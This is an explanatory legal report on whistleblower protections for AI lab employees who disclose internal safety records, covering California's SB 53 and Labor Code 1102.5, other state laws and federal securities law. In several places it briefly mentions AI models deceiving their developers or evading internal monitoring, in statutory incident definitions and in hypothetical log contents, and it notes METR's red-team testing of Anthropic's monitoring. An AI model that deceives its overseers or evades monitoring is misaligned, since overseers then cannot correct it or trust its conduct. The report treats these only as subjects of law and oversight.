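# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees who disclose internal safety information

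## What does an AI lab employee risk by giving safety records to a regulator?

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation, the legal term for such punishment, includes dismissal, demotion, pay cuts and any other penalty the employer imposes because of the report. A report that a statute protects is called a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who receives it and what the employee believed when she made it. The usual test is reasonable belief, which means she needs good grounds for her concern but stays protected if the concern proves mistaken.

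A report about a company that builds the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, may be of little use without documents. If an engineer tells a state official that a model misbehaved in testing, the official needs the test log to check her claim. But the log belongs to the company, and she has probably promised in writing to keep it confidential. Legislators wrote whistleblower statutes mainly to protect employees for reporting information. Other laws largely govern the taking of documents, and an employee can lose under those laws even if the whistleblower statute protects her.

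### What the records contain, and how little of it reaches a regulator

An internal safety record is a company's own document about the risks of its AI systems, such as a test result, an incident log or a risk assessment. Many of these records concern models used inside the company to write code, run evaluations and generate training data for other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should tell outsiders about such models, and the internal records probably cover the same subjects. The list includes how far a model's abilities in fields such as cyberattack differ from those of the public version, and whether the model runs for seconds or for days without a human steering it. Developers should also disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether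 anyone has tested if the model can fool the software that monitors it. According to the paper, no standard procedure exists for reporting any of this.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve harm that has already occurred. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic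 risk. Developers need not report a near miss as an incident if it fits none of the four. They may black out trade secrets in the documents they publish but must keep the full versions for five years, so the company often has a fuller account than the one it releases.

Outsiders sometimes get to examine a lab's internal systems and documents, but only if the company agrees. Charnock and colleagues describe how a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. Anthropic also shared existing internal documents with METR for a review of its report on sabotage risk. A state attorney general can usually demand documents once an investigation is under way, but it is hard to know beforehand that there is something to investigate and which log to ask for.

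The working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed to study AI policy wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices is what the developer has chosen or been required to disclose. The group compared AI developers with tobacco and oil companies. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt, and ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83% while the company called such projections uncertain. These cases show that companies can withhold for decades research that a regulator needs, though they are not evidence of how any AI lab behaves. In the tobacco case, it took litigation to make the papers public.

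*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, calls whistleblowing "likely the only way" for the public and regulators to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That is a little strong, given METR's access, but it is closer to the truth for companies that resist outside scrutiny.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The current debate goes back to 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, and TIME reported that eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems but only weak obligations to share it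 with governments, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

They complained mainly that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". No law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer that predates the passage of SB 53, gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute would protect her only if she had reason to think that the release broke a law or regulation. The governor's working group raised the similar case of a company that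 releases a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap in California by penalising large developers that ignore their own published safety frameworks and by protecting some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget in *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that about 45 states, including California, recognise a "public policy" exception, which lets courts find a dismissal unlawful because it offends an established public interest. He thinks a valid concern about catastrophe should qualify, without proof of an actual violation. LawAI cautions that the exception depends so heavily on the facts that an employee often cannot predict whether a court will apply it, even with a lawyer's help. LawAI's point matters more to an employee deciding whether to disclose records,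 because she can't rely much on protection that she can confirm only by losing her job and suing.

The signatories asked the companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. In return, they accepted that employees should use an adequate channel first, once one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. None of the demands expressly covers copying documents.

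### What the employee stands to lose

Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in California, where employment is at will unless the parties agree otherwise. Under *CA Labor Code § 2922* (Justia, 2024), either side may end a job of no fixed term by giving notice. The employer doesn't need a good reason, as long as the reason isn't illegal. CalChamber's guidance for employers, *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, notes that at-will status alone is no defence to most claims of retaliation or wrongful termination. Whistleblower statutes are therefore exceptions to the at-will rule. If an employee's report falls outside every exception, the company is free to dismiss her, however serious the danger she reported.

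The employee has very likely also signed a confidentiality agreement, which bars her from sharing company information with outsiders. LawAI notes that these agreements are often broad in the technology industry, and few people turn down a job over the hiring paperwork. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but she has to act before any judge rules, so even an unenforceable clause can deter her from reporting.

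Trade secret law applies even if the employee signed nothing. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who wrongfully discloses one, and some statutes also allow criminal charges. Model designs easily fit this definition. Safety records are a less certain fit, though companies have good reason to argue that they qualify. A bare account of an accident may embarrass the company but have no value to a competitor, while a log that describes how engineers trained the model, or which methods failed, might well be valuable.

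An employee could also lose far more than her salary, because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, which they earn in stages over several years. She normally loses any unvested equity, the part she has not yet earned, when the job ends. Transformer reports that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. A contract can also let the company take back vested equity, which she has already earned, even after she leaves. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity, a term for which its chief executive later apologised.

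### Three questions about one act

It is tempting to ask simply whether the law protects an employee who hands over records. The question has no single answer, because it runs together three others:

1. May the company punish her for the disclosure?
2. May the company sue her, or the state prosecute her, over the copying?
3. What happens to the copies?

An AI lab might punish an employee for giving safety records to a regulator, but anti-retaliation statutes limit what it may do as her employer. If the lab dismisses her anyway, she can typically seek compensation or reinstatement. Whether a statute protects her depends on what she reported, whom she reported it to and what she believed about it.

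Liability for copying the records depends mostly on contract, trade secret law and criminal law. Lawyers call it self-help when an employee takes documents without permission instead of getting them through a court or an agency. In these cases, what matters is how she obtained the files, how many she took and what they contained. A ban on retaliation does not by itself protect her from liability for taking them. For that she needs immunity, a rule that she cannot be held liable for the act at all. Since 2016 a federal statute has granted limited immunity. According to LawAI's summary, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It is less clear how far the statute also covers the copying that came before the disclosure, and it seems not to cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

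What happens to the copies depends more on the documents than on the employee. A court may issue a return order, which requires a person to hand documents back and to delete or surrender every copy. A judge may also exclude a document, so that nobody can use it as evidence in that proceeding. Either can happen even if the company had no right to dismiss the employee.

The following example is invented. An engineer at a California lab copies three things:

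- (a) a twelve-page incident log that she uses in her work;
- (b) a folder of 4,000 files that includes model designs;
- (c) a memo from the company's lawyers.

She sends all three to the state attorney general, because she believes that the log reveals a serious danger.

The log is her best document on every factor. She had access to it as part of her job, it is short, and it bears directly on what she is reporting. If her belief is reasonable and a statute covers the kind of danger she is reporting, her report is clearly the kind that whistleblower law is meant to protect. Even so, the company may say that it dismissed her for copying the log, not for reporting what was in it, and a court would then have to decide the real reason. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has led to a dispute of this kind. In an October 2026 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends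 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had dismissed them over their handling of sensitive information. One of the three believes they lost their jobs for putting safety first, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The folder is much harder to defend. She can hardly have read 4,000 files and formed a reasonable belief about each of them, and the model designs are what a competitor would pay for. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company get its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. She did not send the folder to a rival, which counts in her favour. But the company can still argue that most of the files had nothing to do with the danger and ask a court to order their return, however her claim about the log is decided.

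The memo may be the most revealing of the three, but the attorney general may be able to do the least with it. It is privileged if it records a confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and a privileged document normally cannot be used as evidence without the client's consent. The client here is the company, so the engineer cannot give that consent, even if her motives are good.

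After sending one email, she could therefore win a ruling that the company retaliated against her over the log, but be ordered to return the folder and find that no court will admit the memo. The example leaves open whether the log shows a breach of the law or only a danger. If it shows only a danger, she may not win even the retaliation ruling, because her protection then depends on whether any statute covers dangers that are legal.

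## Which disclosures about AI safety do California and other states protect?

Two California statutes protect disclosures about AI safety. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects nearly every employee in the state, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, which begins at section 1107 of the same code, also protects reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. However, it covers only employees who work for one of a few AI developers and whose jobs deal with serious incidents.

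### Section 1102.5: any employee, but only for lawbreaking

Section 1102.5, reproduced by FindLaw, bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who give evidence to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. Disclosures to journalists and campaign groups are not covered. The section applies to both private and public employees, according to CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it does not protect contractors.

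An employer also breaks the law if it punishes an employee, for example by dismissing her, because it believes she may disclose something. Her report is protected even if reporting is part of her job, which matters for safety staff, whose work includes reporting problems.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation, but she can be wrong about the law. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, describes a case where an employee won a jury verdict under section 1102.5 despite misunderstanding what equal pay law forbids. The trial judge threw out the verdict because of that misunderstanding, but the appeal court reversed the judge's decision.

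Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 exempts an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information or lawyer-client communications. If a lab can show that a test log is a trade secret, it can argue that the section allows it to dismiss an employee who disclosed the log, even to a state official.

An employer that violates the section owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies, and the court may order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees.

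### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 chapter applies to employees of a "frontier developer", defined as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. Later that month, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer by now. Employees may have trouble checking whether a developer qualifies, because the transparency reports that SB 53 requires need not include the amount of computation used to train a model.

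A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk makes her company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

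- (A) gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count towards the billion dollars. But the chapter refers to any "foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), not only to models above the 10²⁶ threshold. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

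SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, because a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen. San Francisco Public Press, in an investigation critical of the law, wrongly listed it as giving employees no protection before harm occurs. The mistake probably comes from the neighbouring definition of a "critical safety incident", three of whose four forms require actual harm. That definition determines which employees the chapter covers and, in a slightly narrower version, which incidents companies must report. It does not limit what a covered employee may report.

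Under California's law, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material. This is slightly easier than having to show that it is, which is how *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) describes the test. But the employee must still form a belief about how many casualties would result from an event that has not happened, and the statute sets no minimum probability. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone attack a power grid may have no idea whether five people would die or five hundred. The Institute for Law & AI knows of no precedent for the casualty threshold in whistleblower law and expects it to deter people. It also points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large, and may exclude hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

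### All employees or only covered employees?

Summaries of SB 53 differ on whom it protects. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, mostly describes the law as protecting developers' employees in general. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employers must notify all employees of their rights. San Francisco Public Press, however, reports that only employees in critical safety roles qualify.

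Under the statute, protection depends on what the employee reports. In section 1107.1, the ban on retaliation, the limits on contracts, the notice requirement and the internal reporting channel all apply to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Subdivision (j) preserves section 1102.5 for everyone else, and expressly for reports that a developer has violated SB 53. So any employee is protected when reporting a violation, but only a covered employee is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

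The law is much less clear about who is covered. One of the listed incidents is unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that leads to harm or loss. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading would cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, which seems right because courts must interpret the law liberally. A product engineer who comes across an alarming test result by accident may understand it just as well, but she is in a weaker position.

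### Recipients and contracts

A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list is narrower than that of section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. It leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report their own incidents to that agency. Neither statute clearly protects a covered employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law.

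Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The natural reading is California's, because from 2027 SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports. An employee can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and its staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Members of the public cannot obtain the employee's report through a public records request. The Attorney General may share it with other parts of government but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

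Even if employees are allowed to report a danger, their report may not lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that no federal body has established jurisdiction over such risks.

SB 53 restricts confidentiality agreements, one of the complaints of the "Right to Warn" signatories, more than the older statute does. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but does not mention contracts. SB 53's section 1107.1 adds contracts and bars a developer from enforcing existing ones as well as signing new ones, so an old agreement can't stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected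 under section 1102.5. But a confidentiality agreement can still bind a covered employee who talks to a newspaper, and no express ban on such contracts protects colleagues who are not covered.

The chapter has no provision on canceling or taking back an employee's equity. A company that did either because of a protected report would probably be retaliating, but the Legislature did not list which penalties count as retaliation.

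### The internal channel, the burden of proof and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report catastrophic dangers or violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to message employees without knowing who they are. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This is probably the most useful feature of the channel, because it prevents managers from keeping a complaint from the board indefinitely.

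An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee whose belief was sincere but poorly founded could properly use the channel, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 when the company punishes her.

If she sues, the burden of proof favours her. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. According to the institute, employees who sue under section 1102.5 benefit from a similar rule.

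A covered employee who sues for retaliation can ask the court for a temporary order before the case is decided, such as one that stops the retaliation. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during any appeal, but the company may still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

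The remedies are less certain. The chapter authorises attorney's fees and injunctions and preserves remedies under other laws, but it doesn't mention back pay, reinstatement or punitive damages. Luskin expects litigation over what an employee can recover, while Greenberg Traurig and the Institute for Law & AI expect damages to be available. The penalty of up to $1 million elsewhere in SB 53 doesn't apply to retaliation as such, which leaves the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5. That is too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so any deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

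### How a broken safety promise becomes reportable

SB 53's most useful change for ordinary employees is outside the whistleblower chapter. Large frontier developers must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they apply safeguards, how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage risks from internal use of their models. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code requires them to comply with the framework as well as publish it, and section 22757.15 penalizes failure to do so.

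Suppose a company's framework promises a biological weapons test before any new model goes into wide internal use, and managers skip the test to meet a deadline. Perhaps no law forbade this before 2026, but it now violates a state statute. Under section 1102.5, any employee who has reasonable cause to believe it happened can report it to a government agency without having to estimate how many people might die. The same applies if a developer fails to report a critical safety incident or makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

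The company writes the framework itself, which weakens the protection. If it promises only to "consider appropriate testing", it has committed to little that it could breach. It may also change a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers do not need to have a framework.

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that developers need not report the specifics of a risk from a released model, or act on it, until harm has occurred, so employees must risk their careers to warn the state. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports such employees. Their criticism is fair for dangers that no framework addresses. It is weaker where a company has promised specific safeguards, because the state can penalise the company for not applying them.

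### Who was left out, and why

The bill covered more people when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version describes protection for "employees" without limiting it by role, and LawAI reported that the early bill also covered contractors. According to San Francisco Public Press, early drafts included board members and corporate officers too. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to covered employees. Ganz and Koch write that protections for outside organisations that evaluate models were also removed at the last minute. A company can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from warning a regulator, even if the evaluator found the problem. The bill did become broader in one respect, as the March version required a risk to more than 100 people and the final version lowered that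 number to 50.

Critics thought the result was too narrow. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that the change threatened transparency in a lightly regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. Luskin prefers the pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which includes contractors and has no casualty threshold.

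Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' wish to protect trade secrets seriously. Wiener said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that may be legal, although other states and industries already had such laws. He told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

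The trade secret argument is weaker than it looks because SB 53 already limits recipients outside the company to the Attorney General and federal authorities, and keeps the reports out of public records. A contractor who reports to the same official puts a secret at little more risk than an employee does. Gandhi's stronger argument is that protecting more people would probably lead to more mistaken or self-interested reports. But a state could still limit such reports with the reasonable belief test if it dropped the job role test, which does nothing to separate good reports from bad ones.

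### Copying

SB 53 protects a covered employee for "disclosing" information. It does not address how she obtained the information, whether she may acquire, copy or keep documents, or whether she may send the original record instead of describing it.

A covered employee has a decent argument that the Legislature meant to let her disclose even a secret log to the Attorney General, because section 1107.1 has no equivalent of the exemption for trade secrets and privileged communications in section 1102.5. She can add that courts must read the act liberally to serve its purposes, and that a log is far more useful to an investigator than her memory of it. But the statute gives her no immunity for taking the log. The company can cite section 5, under which the act does not relieve any party of duties under other law, presumably including trade secret law. It can also argue that the copying was unrelated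 to her report and discipline her for that alone.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Accounts conflict on whether New York's law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes such provisions in an early version. San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the state would rely on its existing general statute instead. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among the contents of the amendments that became law on 27 March 2026, but a one-line wiki summary is weak evidence. An employee in New York would be safer assuming that only the general statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, applies.

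New York's whistleblower law is in some ways better for an AI lab employee than California's SB 53. The state widened it in January 2022 to protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by their employer, as Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains. Proskauer notes that it now includes former employees and independent contractors. The law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI says that significant harm to even one person is enough. But employees normally have to go to their employer first. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including when an employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence.

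Illinois copied much of California's law and expanded the list of who can receive disclosures. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's formal name, defines a covered employee as California does, and its section 20 repeats most of California's rules on contracts, notices and internal reporting. Section 20 also permits disclosures to the state's emergency management agency, a recipient that California's law oddly omits. But it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and attorney's fees, and section 25 rules out any private right to sue over violations of the act.

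The amendment in section 90 matters more because it changes Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The general act already protects employees in any role who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no casualty threshold. A safety researcher in Illinois would probably do better to rely on the general act than on the AI chapter. She will also have less to report for a year, since the duty to have a safety framework begins only in 2028.

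Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026. Its rules resemble California's but do not list a model's escape from human control as a separate route to catastrophic risk. The section also forbids developers to make or enforce rules, policies or contracts that permit retaliation, which differs slightly from forbidding retaliation itself. The Attorney General enforces the section, with a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation.

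### The engineer's disclosure under the California statutes

The engineer in the previous section's example sent California's Attorney General a twelve-page incident log, a folder of 4,000 files and a lawyers' memo. The Attorney General is an eligible recipient under both statutes, so whether either statute protects the engineer depends on what the log contains.

Suppose an engineer's report shows that a model deceived the company's monitoring during ordinary internal work, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and that the company had not told the state a month later. SB 53 requires the company to do so within 15 days. The engineer has reasonable cause to suspect a violation, so her report qualifies for protection under section 1102.5 whatever her job is. It also qualifies under SB 53 if she is a covered employee.

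Now suppose the company did report the incident on time and followed its framework, but kept using the model, which she still thinks is dangerous. She has no violation to report, so section 1102.5 no longer protects her. SB 53 might protect her if she is responsible for such incidents and has good grounds to think the model could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Her use of the log at work is some evidence of responsibility, but not proof. The log's account of deception would not be enough on its own, because she has to connect it to harm on that scale.

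If the log instead shows that the model gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, she is probably unprotected under both statutes, because conventional explosives are not on SB 53's list of weapons and releasing such a model may not break any law. LawAI used this example against the early bill. In California she would have to rely on the public policy exception, which is unpredictable. The general statutes of New York and Illinois would probably cover the same report.

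The folder adds little to any version of her case. Most of the files show neither a violation nor a danger, and an exemption in section 1102.5 leaves the company free to act against her for disclosing the trade secrets in them. The same exemption applies to the memo. If she is a covered employee and the memo itself describes the danger, she can argue that SB 53 protects its disclosure, but she would be asking a court to infer from the Legislature's silence that it meant to override lawyer-client confidentiality.

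## What does federal law protect, and what would the pending bill add?

No federal whistleblower statute deals specifically with AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would change that, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). For now, an employee who wants federal protection has to show that her concern falls under a law Congress wrote for another field, usually securities law, which protects people who report that a company has deceived its investors. If her lab works for the government, a less familiar law on federal contractors may suit her better.

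### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. She can report to a federal agency, Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court held that to win a claim, she must show that her report contributed to the punishment, but not that the company intended to retaliate.

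Section 806 covers Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic developed as private companies, which the statute generally covers only once they sell shares to the public. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended the statute to employees of a private firm that advised publicly traded mutual funds. An engineer at a private lab could argue that her employer is likewise a contractor of a publicly traded company that sells the lab's models. She would be unwise to rely on this argument, because lower courts have tended to read Lawson narrowly and a dangerous test result has little to do with fraud on that company's shareholders.

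The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private employers and offers more compensation, since an employee who wins can recover double her lost wages. But it protects only "whistleblowers", which it defines as people who give the SEC information about a securities violation. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected violations and said the company dismissed him for it. He had not told the SEC, so in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The justices relied on the wording of the definition and on the act's purpose of getting people to bring information to the SEC. Under the SEC's current rules, the employee must also have made her report in writing before the retaliation.

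This gives employees at a private lab a reason not to raise concerns internally first. The "Right to Warn" letter accepts that they should do so if the company has an adequate channel. But an employee who does that and is fired before she writes to the SEC may have no claim under either securities statute, because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't cover her employer and Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC. Even if she writes to the SEC first, what she then tells her manager may not be protected, because Dodd-Frank covers internal reports mainly by referring back to Sarbanes-Oxley.

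Protection also depends on who receives the report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, and Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC. The engineer emailed her log to California's attorney general, so she meets neither requirement, whatever the log contains.

### When a safety statement deceives investors

An employee's report about a dangerous model qualifies as a report of a securities violation only if she connects the danger to something the company told investors or had a duty to tell them.

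The main prohibition, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids a company to make a false statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, or to omit a material fact when the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To prove fraud, the SEC must also show that the company knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it. The rule applies to private funding rounds as well as to shares traded on an exchange.

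Suppose a lab tells investors in a funding round that no model has ever got past its internal monitoring, but an engineer's log shows that one did two months earlier. The statement is specific and false, and an investor might well care, since a serious incident could delay a product or bring in regulators. If the engineer reports the discrepancy to the SEC, she has a good argument that Dodd-Frank protects her. She needs a reasonable belief that the lab committed fraud, not proof.

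Suppose the lab told investors nothing about its monitoring. The Supreme Court held in Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. The company must have said something that its silence makes misleading. A listed company must also disclose risks in its filings, but a private lab mostly doesn't have to. Vague statements don't help the employee much either, because courts usually treat a claim such as "we take safety extremely seriously" as too general for any investor to rely on.

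This makes protection rather arbitrary. If two labs had the same incident, employees who reported it could have less protection at the lab that had been careful not to make safety promises to investors.

Employees of listed companies have somewhat broader protection. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of wire fraud, and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, held in Sylvester v. Parexel (2011) that an employee need not allege fraud against shareholders. A lab that tries to win a hospital contract by falsely saying it has tested a model may be committing wire fraud. An employee who reports this has a plausible claim to protection even if investors knew the truth.

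The SEC has punished false statements about AI. In March 2024, it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Those cases concerned what the technology could do for clients, a question much closer to the SEC's ordinary work than whether a model might help someone make a weapon. An employee can be protected for making a report that the SEC lacks the expertise to pursue and has little inclination to take up.

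### Rule 21F-17 and OpenAI's exit agreements

Dodd-Frank also led the SEC to adopt Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule bars any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for agreements that protect lawyer-client communications, so it wouldn't free the engineer to send the SEC her company's legal memo.

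The SEC can fine a company for restricting whistleblowers without showing that it silenced anyone. In 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that required witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's approval before discussing them. The SEC said it knew of no case in which KBR had enforced the form. Private companies can be penalized too. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. These awards are worth 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million, and they're a large part of why people report.

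In May 2024, Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, which tied vested equity to a promise not to criticise the company and forbade departing employees to mention that the agreements existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, released most of them from the promise, and removed the term from its standard exit papers.

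Rule 21F-17 had little to do with Kokotajlo keeping his equity, because it protects only communication with the SEC and he wanted to be free to warn the public. He kept his equity because the story embarrassed OpenAI, and perhaps because the company needed to keep the goodwill of its remaining researchers.

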